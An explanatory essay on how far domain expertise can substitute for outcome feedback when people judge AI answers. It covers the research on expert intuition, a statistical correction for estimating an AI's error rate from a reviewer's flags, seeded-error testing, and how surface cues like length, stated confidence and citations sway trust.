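# Domain expertise as a partial substitute for outcome feedback in judging AI output

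## Why people often never learn whether an AI answer was right

People ask AI systems such as ChatGPT about symptoms, contracts, code and essays, and often never find out whether the answer was right. PBS reported on an assistant principal named Wilson, who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and regularly asks ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment needs a doctor's appointment or whether she can just keep an eye on it. Suppose the answer is that she can wait, and ten days later the pain is gone. The answer may have been right, but it may also have missed a serious condition whose symptoms have subsided for now, or the pain may have been a kind that goes away regardless of the advice. She would need an examination to find out which, and she asked the AI so that she could avoid having one.

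Outcome feedback is psychologists' term for learning afterwards whether an answer or decision was right. People ordinarily use it to find out how far to trust an adviser. Without it, they need something else to go on, and the obvious candidate is knowledge of the subject. A doctor reading an AI's advice about a patient's pain, for example, can check it against the symptoms without waiting to see how the pain develops. How well such knowledge replaces outcome feedback is partly a question about AI and partly a much older question about what expertise is.

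Wilson's habit is common. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, in which about 42% of those who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a doctor or other professional. In a later poll, KFF found that most people who get health information from AI or social media feel able to tell true from false, and suggested that this may be why so few of them check.

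### How the results go missing

Some results come too late for people to learn much from them. If an AI reads a scan as clear and a tumour is found eighteen months later, the doctor who accepted the reading may never hear of it. If she does, she still has to work out whether the tumour was visible on the original scan. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review of the psychological research, describe emergency doctors as facing much the same problem without AI. They see the immediate effect of a treatment but little of what follows, and later treatment and the patient's behaviour make the outcomes they do hear about harder to interpret.

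In other cases, no result ever shows whether the AI was right. In 2025 a man who posts online as nthmonkey used the chatbot Claude to go through a $195,000 hospital bill for a relative who had died. By his own account, summarised by the health-cost journalists at An Arm and a Leg, Claude helped him find more than $100,000 in charges that broke the rules of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme. He wrote to the hospital threatening legal action and publicity, and MedBound Times' *How an AI Chatbot Helped a U.S. Family Slash $195,000 Hospital Bill* gives the final settlement as $33,000. The settlement doesn't show whether the analysis was accurate, because it contains no ruling on the disputed charges. A hospital may drop a claim because the claim is unsound or because it wants to avoid the publicity.

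With some decisions, people see the result of only the option they chose. Managers learn how the people they hired turned out but, as Larrick and Feiler point out, not how the rejected candidates would have done. Adding an AI that ranks applicants doesn't change this. If a manager rejects someone the AI recommended, she never learns whether the recommendation was good. She also never learns whether the AI was right about the applicants that she and the AI both turned down.

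For some questions, no later event could show whether the AI's answer was right. Two experienced teachers may disagree about whether an essay deserves the B that an AI gave it, and nothing that happens later will show which of them was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, put many historical, interpersonal and political questions in this class. They also mention job applications and business decisions, where people learn the outcome, but it depends on so many things that failure is poor evidence about the advice.

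### What people do with results when they have them

Suppose a woman uses an AI to write spreadsheet formulas and to find the opening hours of public offices, and sees the result of each within a day. After two months, 48 of 50 formulas have produced totals that match her accounts, while 4 of 10 opening times have been wrong. She now pastes in the formulas after a glance and looks up the hours herself. Her trust has become calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right on each kind of task, which is 96% for the formulas and 60% for the hours. If she had kept relying on the AI's wrong opening times, that would have been over-reliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong. Rejecting the correct formulas because of the wrong opening times would have been under-reliance, which is rejecting output that is right.

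Researchers measure these two errors by sorting decisions into four groups, according to whether the person followed or overrode the AI and whether the AI was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this in an experiment with AI advice on German market listings. The sorting requires knowing the correct answer. An experimenter does, but a user at home usually knows only whether she followed the advice.

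Fairly direct evidence shows that seeing outcomes changes how much people rely on AI. In an earlier experiment, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who saw outcomes relied on the AI more over time, but relied on it less after its advice had hurt their performance. People who saw no outcomes showed neither pattern.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues give a clearer test, because the AI's record was either all right or all wrong. In one of them, students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of these with an AI instructed to argue for a given answer. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with the others. Half the students were told the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the AI argued against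 an answer that the student had got right and felt very sure of (95% confident, on average). Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave way if the AI had been right until then and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance, so four wrong answers out of four did not make students less likely to give way. The AI was trying hard to persuade, which an ordinary assistant may not do, so the percentages probably overstate how often people would normally give way, but the comparison between the groups does not depend on that.

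The students behind the 67% figure had drawn the right lesson from the record, and this made them the easiest to mislead on the fifth question. A person can learn from a track record how often an adviser is right, but not which answers are wrong. To judge a particular answer, she has to examine it, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

Much of the research on people working with AI does not include outcome feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed 74 studies and found that only 10 gave it to participants in any condition. They compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. In studies where the AI explained its advice but people saw no results, the pair did worse by about 0.3 standard deviations. In studies with both explanations and results, the pair did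 better by an estimated 0.3, though the margin of error included zero. Other differences between the two groups of studies may explain this contrast. Still, it makes sense that explanations help little if people never find out which ones were good. Even when people do get feedback, according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), their opinion of the AI may not change or may change too little, and sometimes their opinion changes but their reliance on the AI does not.

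### Expertise as stored feedback

Like a beginner, an expert judging an AI answer doesn't know the outcome of the case at hand, but she knows the outcomes of earlier cases. This is the main reason for treating expertise as a partial substitute for feedback, and it follows from a widely held account of expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein adopt the definition of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which provides the answer. Their best example is a group of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses had learned the cues from earlier infants whose outcomes they knew, but at first they couldn't explain how they recognized the infection. Researchers identified the cues by interviewing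 them about particular incidents. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

Experts can also learn from other people's outcome feedback, for example through textbooks. The same research produced a training programme that taught the signs to new nurses. Larrick and Feiler point out more generally that a medical student starts from thousands of past studies and does not have to discover treatments by trial and error.

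An expert's store of experience is only as good as the feedback that went into it. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein the successes of fire commanders, but in their 2009 paper they agreed that intuitive skill requires long practice, rapid and unequivocal feedback, and an environment regular enough for cues to predict outcomes. A burning building usually shows some sign before it collapses, but there is no public sign of where a share price will go next, because the market would already have acted on it. In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

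Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached a similar view by asking why some researchers kept finding impressive experts and others kept finding poor ones. He concluded that they had studied different kinds of task. Livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed badly. The tasks in the first group had predictable outcomes, available feedback, and material that doesn't change while the expert examines it.

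A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day and knows within 24 hours whether it rained. In a study that Larrick and Feiler cite, it rained on 90% of the days when forecasters had predicted a 90% chance of rain. A clinical psychologist, by contrast, may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition she diagnosed. Early studies found practising clinicians no better at diagnosis than psychology students.

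How much expertise helps should depend on why the result is missing. It should help most when the user never learns the result but the profession knows the results of similar cases. Most scans get no prompt follow-up, but medicine has many scans with known outcomes, and when a case settles, a lawyer can still read the rulings in cases that did not. Expertise should help less in hiring, where nobody learns how rejected candidates would have done, and least with an essay, where past examples come only with other people's opinions.

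### Why expertise is narrow

Expertise also varies by task within a profession. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, and Kahneman and Klein think such "fractionated expertise" is the rule. Auditors may be good at assessing accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and even weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), whose method for evaluating AI encodes the judgment of professionals, suggest that intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment arguably contain important tasks that meet Kahneman and Klein's 2009 conditions. Shanteau, however, lists intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. These views can both be true if some tasks within those jobs come with good feedback and others do not, but then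 a job title alone is weak evidence that someone can check a given answer.

An expert may not notice when she has left her own field, because a sound intuition and an unfounded one feel the same. Mars (2026) argues in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that neighbouring fields are the dangerous ones because they share vocabulary and familiar-looking patterns with the expert's own. She recognises the patterns and feels no uncertainty that would prompt a closer look, although the underlying causes are different. Thinking harder may not help, since she reasons with the models of her own field. For example, a tax lawyer reading an AI's answer on immigration law knows what a statute looks like and how an exception works, but may miss that the exception she has in mind does not exist there. Mars also predicts that experts in this position will do worse than novices,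 but the paper offers no new data, so this claim is best treated as a hypothesis. However, in Klein's experience, weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, tend to decline questions outside their competence.

### Doing a task and checking it

Being able to do a job is also different from being able to check someone else's attempt at it, and checking is sometimes easier. Few people can find the one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but people recognise "sky" once they hear it. Weaker chess grandmasters could follow the star players' ideas when someone led them through, but could not have found them alone. If AI answers were all easier to check than to produce, a modest amount of knowledge would help a lot in judging them.

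But even an easy check helps only if someone does it. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents for the ball. Adding the two prices shows that this is wrong, because the total would be $1.20. Yet Kahneman and Klein report error rates of about 50% at the top American universities and 90% at some less selective ones, even though these students can all add.

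Skill may also depend on how the expert normally takes in a case. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from a written list of the features visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list, whether or not the photograph followed, apparently because it disrupted their routine for deciding what to look at. An AI's written summary of a case resembles that list, so a doctor who is excellent at diagnosing patients directly may be less good at judging a diagnosis from a summary.

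There are three things to find out. The first is whether people who know a subject catch more of an AI's errors than beginners do, without also rejecting more of its right answers, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The second is whether catching errors lets them calibrate their trust in the AI. Jones and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Over the first four questions, students in their no-feedback group gave way to the AI 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood and 81% of the time when it argued for the truth. Yet on the fifth question, they trusted the AI that had always been wrong no less than the one that had always been right. The third is whether the ability to catch errors lasts once the AI does most of the work, because what people learned from feedback on the job may fade when they stop doing it.

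## Measuring how much your own checks tell you

A person who never learns whether an AI's answers were right still knows how many of them she rejected. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI 100 questions about drug interactions and rejects 13 of the answers. The AI's error rate may not be 13%, because some of the answers she rejected may have been right, and she probably accepted some wrong ones. To work out the error rate, she needs to know how often she makes each kind of mistake.

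Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease tests. A test misses some sick people and gives a positive result for some healthy ones, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are sick. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) gives a correction for this, which works just as well for a person checking AI answers.

### From flags to an error rate

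The correction uses four quantities. The AI's true error rate, e, is the share of its answers that are wrong, which is what the pharmacist wants to know. Her flag rate, r, is the share of all answers that she flags as wrong, which she can count. Her catch rate, h, is the share of wrong answers that she flags. Her false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right answers that she flags.

Wrong answers make up a share e of the total, and she flags a share h of them, so they contribute e·h to her flag rate. Right answers make up the remaining 1 − e, and she flags a share f of those. Adding the two gives

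r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

which is the same as r = f + e·(h − f). Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by h − f gives

e = (r − f) / (h − f)

The top of the fraction subtracts the flags she would have raised even if every answer had been right. Dividing by h − f then scales up the rest to allow for the errors she missed. If she catches 44% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones, a flag rate of 13.4% means the AI is wrong 10% of the time.

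In this case the uncorrected figure was not far off, because her missed errors and false alarms partly cancelled out. They would not if the AI were much worse. If half its answers were wrong, she would flag only 27% of all its answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction where one AI grades another, and they show that the uncorrected figure consistently makes good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better.

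The difference h − f is a simple measure of discrimination, which is how well a reviewer separates right answers from wrong ones, apart from any general tendency to trust or doubt. If the pharmacist becomes more suspicious of everything, h and f both rise, but her discrimination improves only if h rises more than f.

When h equals f, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The reason, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, is that a test that is as likely to be positive in healthy people as in sick ones gives the same share of positives however common the disease is. A beginner can easily be in this position. If she flags 12% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, she will flag 12% of the total whether the AI is nearly perfect or nearly always wrong. The formula does work for someone who flags right answers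 more often than wrong ones, as long as she knows by how much.

### What twelve experts caught

An experiment with teachers gives realistic values for h and f. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos and asked twelve people with teaching experience to check its scores. They first watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and its reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5.

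The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but had not mentioned that some of its marks were seeded errors. A seeded error is a mistake someone adds on purpose to test whether reviewers catch it. Here, the researchers had moved the AI's mark up or down by at least two points. They later discarded 8 of these changes as unsuitable, leaving 26.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the seeded errors and flagged 10% of the marks that the AI had got right. The larger the error, the more often they caught it:

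| Size of the seeded error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

They also caught more of the marks that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%).

These figures come from only 26 errors in 12 videos. A mark counted as "right" if it was within one point of a reference mark, which a single researcher set after reading both the experts' and the AI's comments. The experts agreed only moderately with one another in their first-round marks. The researchers dropped any seeded error that a reviewer could not have spotted from the video alone, so the 44% mostly reflects judgment about teaching and very little specialist knowledge of physics or biology. Experts who spotted a bad mark did not always change their own. But the study reports both of the rates that the correction needs, for the same reviewers.

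### A worked example

Suppose an expert with these rates checks 100 answers from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. That rate is plausible because the AI in the experiment was more than a point away from the reference on 6 of the 86 marks that the researchers had left unchanged. On average, the expert will flag 4.4 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, so about 33% of the answers she flags (4.4 of 13.4) are wrong. Of the 86.6 answers she accepts, 5.6 (6.5%) are wrong.

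Suppose a beginner flags 15% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. She will flag 12.3 answers, almost as many as the expert, but only 12% of the answers she flags are wrong. Of the answers she accepts, 9.7% are wrong.

| | Expert (h = 0.44, f = 0.10) | Invented beginner (h = 0.15, f = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged, out of 100 | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 33% | 12% |
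| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Standard error of the estimated error rate | 10 points | 109 points |

Before anyone checks it, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. A flag from the expert more than triples that chance, while a flag from the beginner hardly changes it. The expert's approval is less informative than her flag. It lowers the chance of an error only to 6.5%, because she catches just 44% of errors.

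The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. If h and f are known exactly, it is

√( r·(1 − r) / n ) / (h − f)

where n is the number of answers checked. The top of this fraction is the ordinary uncertainty from counting flags in a small batch, and it is about 3 points for both reviewers. The expert's is then divided by 0.34, which gives 10 points, and the beginner's by 0.03, which gives 109. The expert's estimate is rough: a result of 10% is compatible with anything from zero to about 30%. The beginner's is useless. If she happens to flag 16 answers, the formula gives an error rate of 133%, and if she flags 10, it gives −67%.

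*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, uses the same correction and sets any estimate below zero to zero. Replacing negative estimates with zero did little harm there because the study's classifier had a catch rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. It would mislead the beginner, because her estimate would fall below zero about four times in ten, and she would record each time that the AI never makes mistakes.

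By the same arithmetic, the expert can estimate the error rate about as precisely by flagging 100 answers as by learning whether nine answers were actually right. The beginner would have to check more than 1,300 answers to learn as much as she would from one such outcome. The expert could bring her standard error down to 5 points by checking about 400 answers, but the beginner would need to check about 48,000.

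Calibrated trust requires a separate error rate for each kind of task, which makes the estimates even rougher. If the expert's 100 answers are spread evenly over ten subjects, the standard error for each subject is about 32 points. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difficulty in estimating AI models' accuracy in each of 20 subjects from the reactions of simulated users, who were sometimes mistaken and sometimes gave no usable reaction. For 14 of the 18 models, after sessions of 50 questions, using one overall figure for every subject was more accurate than four methods of estimating each subject separately.

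### Where the two rates come from

The expert cannot work out h and f from the answers she has been checking, because she doesn't know which of them were wrong. She needs cases with known answers. So expertise can never entirely replace outcome feedback, because someone has to have learned the truth about some cases before anyone can measure how informative her checks are.

She can get such cases by having a colleague seed errors. The colleague takes AI answers that a reliable source has confirmed, makes some of them wrong, and shuffles the batch. She then flags a share h of the altered answers and a share f of the unaltered ones. Researchers used seeding to test experts long before current AI systems. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, a journal once sent its reviewers trial reports with nine major errors added, and the 607 reviewers found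 an average of 2.6.

Airports seed errors on a far larger scale. Their X-ray systems project images of bombs, guns and knives onto a small percentage of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. About 100 images per officer were enough to separate stronger officers from weaker ones with modest reliability, but it took about 200 to reach the reliability that testing experts recommend when a result has consequences for the person tested.

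Officers who noticed more of the projected images also did better in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But they caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so a 90% score on the images did not mean that an officer would find 90% of real weapons. The airport's data also lacked the false-alarm rate, f, which is needed to turn a catch rate into an error rate. The system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which contained something like an oversized bottle of liquid.

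When the AI is usually right, measuring the false-alarm rate takes more cases than measuring the catch rate, because most of the answers the expert sees are right and she could flag them by mistake. By the variance formula Lee and colleagues use, someone with 100 known cases and the expert's rates would do best with about 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. They suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to choose the final split.

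The correction becomes unreliable when one of its rates is based on too few cases. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. But the false-alarm rate came from just 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The standard error was 3.7 points, larger than the corrected estimate itself, and about four-fifths of the variance came from those 32 women. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations, based one of its rates for a film catalogue on only three known cases, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

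The expert can also ask a specialist to review a sample of her decisions instead of seeding errors. The sample has to include answers she accepted, because those contain the errors she missed. Suppose she has flagged 134 answers out of 1,000. The specialist reviews 50 of the flagged answers and finds 16 wrong, then reviews 50 of the accepted ones and finds 3 wrong. Scaled up to all 1,000 answers, that is about 43 errors among the flagged answers and 52 among the accepted ones. The expert has caught about 43 of 95 errors, so h is about 45%. She has also flagged about 91 of the 905 correct answers, so f is about 10%.

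This approach uses the AI's real mistakes, which may differ from any that a colleague would think of. But it is slow, because the specialist has to read many correct answers to find a few wrong ones, and a count as low as three is very uncertain. The specialist's sample also gives a direct estimate of the AI's error rate, 9.5%, without the formula. Knowing h and f is useful only if the expert later checks new answers that no specialist will see, and if her rates stay the same.

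### When the measured rates mislead

The measured catch rate applies only to errors like the ones in the test. Suppose a colleague seeds only glaring errors, and the expert catches 55% of them, as the teachers did with errors of four points. If the AI's real errors are subtle and she catches 29% of them, an AI that is wrong 10% of the time will appear to be wrong about 4% of the time.

Some kinds of error may be missing from the test, or from the form on which reviewers record what they find. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI system that takes food and drink orders and a second AI that judges its conversations. The judge could mark a conversation down for only three things: misunderstanding the customer, a poor brand voice, or a lack of personalisation. Half of the 30 recurring faults that human reviewers confirmed fell under none of these, including items that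 appeared in the cart without being ordered. The judge often mentioned faults with the cart or with confirming an order in its written notes, but it filed nearly all of them under brand voice. The automatic check that could fail a conversation did not use these scores, and it passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people found 23 defects. When a check flags nothing, no correction can recover the error rate from its count. A badly designed form could cause the same problem for a human reviewer, so it is worth leaving room on the form for unexpected errors.

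Errors that the expert and the AI share are harder to deal with. If the AI repeats a misconception that the expert also holds, she will flag it no more often than a right answer. If half of the AI's errors are of this kind, her flag rate drops from 13.4% to 11.7%, and the formula leaves out the shared errors, giving an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%. Shared errors are most likely when both learned from the same sources, for example if the AI repeats an outdated guideline from the textbooks that the expert trained on. Seeding won't help if the colleague who writes the seeded errors believes the guideline too.

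Adding more reviewers may not help either. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the narrator of one biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and all twelve experts accepted the explanation in the first round. One commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI noticed the mistake, but if it hadn't, every available opinion would have supported the wrong explanation.

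Researchers can measure shared errors if they record the reviewer's judgment before showing her the AI's. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applies a set of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians. One of them is how often the clinician and the AI were both wrong when the clinician's first decision matched the AI's. A user without outcomes cannot calculate this rate, and can only look for evidence that neither she nor the AI relied on, such as a new laboratory test.

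Reviewers who know they are being tested may also check more carefully. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories stopping their other work to concentrate on test samples. The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids this by slipping mock cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff from outside the firearms section prepare the evidence and package it as the police would. In 51 such cases, the examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons. Anyone measuring h and f has to decide in advance whether "not sure" counts as a flag, because the choice greatly affects the results when so many answers are inconclusive.

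Reviewers who don't know which items are seeded may still notice that something looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six projected images contained an object at an unnatural angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. The effect on the overall score was small. They estimate that without these images, officers would have missed 12.8% of the projected threats instead of 11.7%. Reviewers could spot a clumsily altered AI answer in the same way if one sentence is in a different style from the rest.

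People are also worse at noticing things that are rare. This is one reason airports plant fake threats, which keep officers alert, but the same effect distorts measurement. If half the answers in a test are wrong but only one in ten is wrong in everyday work, the expert will probably catch a larger share of the errors in the test. Extra care, artificial-looking errors and frequent errors all push the measured catch rate too high, which makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

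Finally, the rates may change when the AI does. In Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), one AI judge marked two other models' answers to the same biology questions, and its h − f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Human reviewers' rates may vary less, but a new version of an AI system could well make mistakes that are harder to see, and an expert who kept using her old rates would mistake the drop in her flags for improvement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI in software development, recommends testing reviewers on seeded faults at regular intervals and without AI help. This would also detect a decline in the reviewers' skill, which they might not notice themselves.

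## Surface cues and domain checks in judging an answer

A person may notice that an answer is wrong from surface cues or by running a domain check, and her catch rate doesn't show which she used. Surface cues are features anyone can see without knowing the subject, such as length, fluency, confidence, layout or the presence of citations. A domain check is a test that uses knowledge of the subject, such as comparing a diagnosis with the patient's symptoms. Surface cues take almost no time to use, but they improve discrimination only if wrong answers tend to look different from right ones.

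### One answer read in two ways

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist who questioned an AI about the scientist's own papers. The scientist asked how a large array of microphones had gone through "shake-down" testing, the trial runs that reveal faults before regular use. The AI replied in three sentences. The first gave the place and year of the test. The second said that the array had worked normally and that only 8 of its 185 microphones had needed replacing. The third said that the sensors had faced extremes of temperature and humidity during the deployment.

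All three sentences look good on the surface. The place and date suggest that someone looked them up, "8 out of 185" is precise, the remark about humidity makes the answer seem thorough, and nothing in it sounds unsure.

Domain checks take longer. Anyone with the paper can look up the place and year in the first sentence. They can also look up the 8 microphones, but to judge whether a 4% failure rate is normal, they have to know how often such microphones usually fail. Even a beginner could notice that the third sentence describes conditions during deployment, although the question was about testing before it. But she couldn't tell whether the AI had strayed from the question or was using "deployment" to mean setting up the array for the test.

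The scientist judged the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the first and most important shakedown test, where the team learned most of its lessons about improving the array. A reader could confirm every sentence against the paper and still not notice the omission.

### What each check needs

Domain checks differ in what they demand of the reader, and a beginner with enough time and access can run some of them.

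| What the check needs | Example | Could a beginner do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A remembered fact | Knowing that "BVI noise" means blade vortex interaction | Not from memory, but she can often look it up |
| A source she can open | Finding the 8 faulty microphones in the paper | Yes, if she can follow the source |
| A causal or logical test | Asking whether the described mechanism could produce the effect | Contradictions and sums, yes; mechanisms, seldom |
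| A sense of what is missing | Noticing that the answer skips the main test | Seldom |

The first and third examples come from the same study. The AI expanded "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem", and a beginner could have become suspicious from the last letter alone, which doesn't fit. The AI also described a diffractive optic as changing light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. An expert pointed out that it works by diffraction, as its name indicates. A beginner might notice that too, but might just as easily mistake "diffusion" for diffraction.

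Some logical tests depend on background knowledge. One engineer asked about a safety system that comes on only in a crash, and noticed that the AI's answer didn't account for the fact that a crash isn't normal operation. The contradiction is obvious only to someone who knows when the system comes on.

A beginner can check an AI's answer by reading a source it cites, such as a court case, instead of relying on memory. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT. Most felt able to judge accuracy on familiar subjects, and others relied on outside checks. But reading a source takes some knowledge too. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers compare two AI answers about scientific literature and vote for the better one. Three of the paper's authors, themselves researchers, reviewed 150 of these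 votes and could not judge 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough.

Omissions are the hardest errors for a beginner to notice, because the answer contains no sign of them. An expert in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues worried that readers would never know the AI had ignored a whole section of a paper unless they had read the paper closely themselves.

### Length and stated confidence

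Researchers can measure how much a surface cue sways people by changing the cue and keeping the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this method in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had 179 people, most without specialist knowledge of the questions, read an AI's answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The AI presented the same answer in nine ways, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the AI model, and the statements without an explanation had nine.

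People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. The data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised trust more than short ones as if length made no difference. But the extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guesswork.

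Stated confidence also had a strong effect. With all three AI models, trust rose when the stated confidence went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure", and again from "somewhat sure" to "sure". The effect also appears in languages other than English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time on average. The AI's confidence can even matter more than its correctness. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

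An explanation can help a reader if it gives her something to check. In the second experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten claims about visitors to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the claims were wrong. People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the right ones, at 1.63 against 1.11. A second group, who also saw the code behind the claims and its output, rated the wrong ones 0.03 and the right ones 2.40, although 16 of the 30 had little or no coding experience. Some errors could be spotted without programming skill. For example, one claim said the shop had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, but the code gave 1,844.

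A third group saw the steps of the analysis with each error marked in red, and their rating of the wrong claims fell to −2.17. This is the largest effect in the experiment, but it is the weakest evidence about checking, because the researchers put red marks only where there was an error. The colour was therefore a perfectly reliable surface cue, and people could get the right result by trusting it.

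### Citations

Citations should help a reader as the code did, because she can open them and compare them with the answer, but few people do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants were randomly shown no citations, one or five. Some saw links from a web search on the answer, and others saw unrelated links left over from earlier participants' questions.

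Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so nearly all of the increase came with the first citation. Answers with irrelevant links were trusted 0.27 less than answers with relevant ones, and only about 0.13 more than answers with no citations. The researchers conclude that even random citations raise trust. The 0.13 difference is weak support for that claim, especially because their analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people. Participants seldom checked the links, which is a clearer result. They could see a link's web address by moving the mouse over it, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%.

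Votes on AI answers provide more data, but under less controlled conditions. On an "arena" website, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed AI systems and picks the better one. Researchers then estimate how much each feature of an answer affects its odds of winning. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from the general public on answers that draw on web searches. Zhao and colleagues made similar estimates from the votes of 102 researchers on SciArena. In the table, a higher number means a larger boost to the odds, and a negative number means the feature lowered them.

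| Feature of the answer | Public (Search Arena) | Researchers (SciArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| More citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| More citations that don't support it | 0.27 | −0.15 |

The most informative comparison is in the last row. The public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while the researchers penalised citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. We would expect this if the researchers were running domain checks and the public was counting citations. But the two groups judged different questions, the researchers had an hour's training, and SciArena removes bold text and bullet points before anyone votes. In both cases, an AI also classified the citations as supporting or irrelevant. So expertise probably explains only part of the difference.

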